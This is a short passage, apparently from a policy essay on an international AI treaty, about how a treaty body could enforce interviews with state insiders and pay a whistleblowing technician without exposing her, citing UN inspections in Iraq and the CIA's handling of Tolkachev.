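The treaty body couldn't make the state open its border either. UN inspectors had an explicit right to interview Iraqi scientists abroad, but apparently no such interviews took place. The treaty body could still report the refusal to every party as a separate violation, and the draft allows the council to respond with sanctions or by requiring the state to give up AI hardware. Her government would have to weigh punishing one technician against keeping its access to AI chips. Again, this threat would be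 credible only if her government lost its veto.

An insider would be safer if nobody identified her, and a sudden request to emigrate would help her government identify her. The treaty body should therefore not make payment depend on her leaving. It could keep the money in an account abroad, as the CIA did for Tolkachev, and let her claim it years later, or it could pay a relative who already lives in another country.
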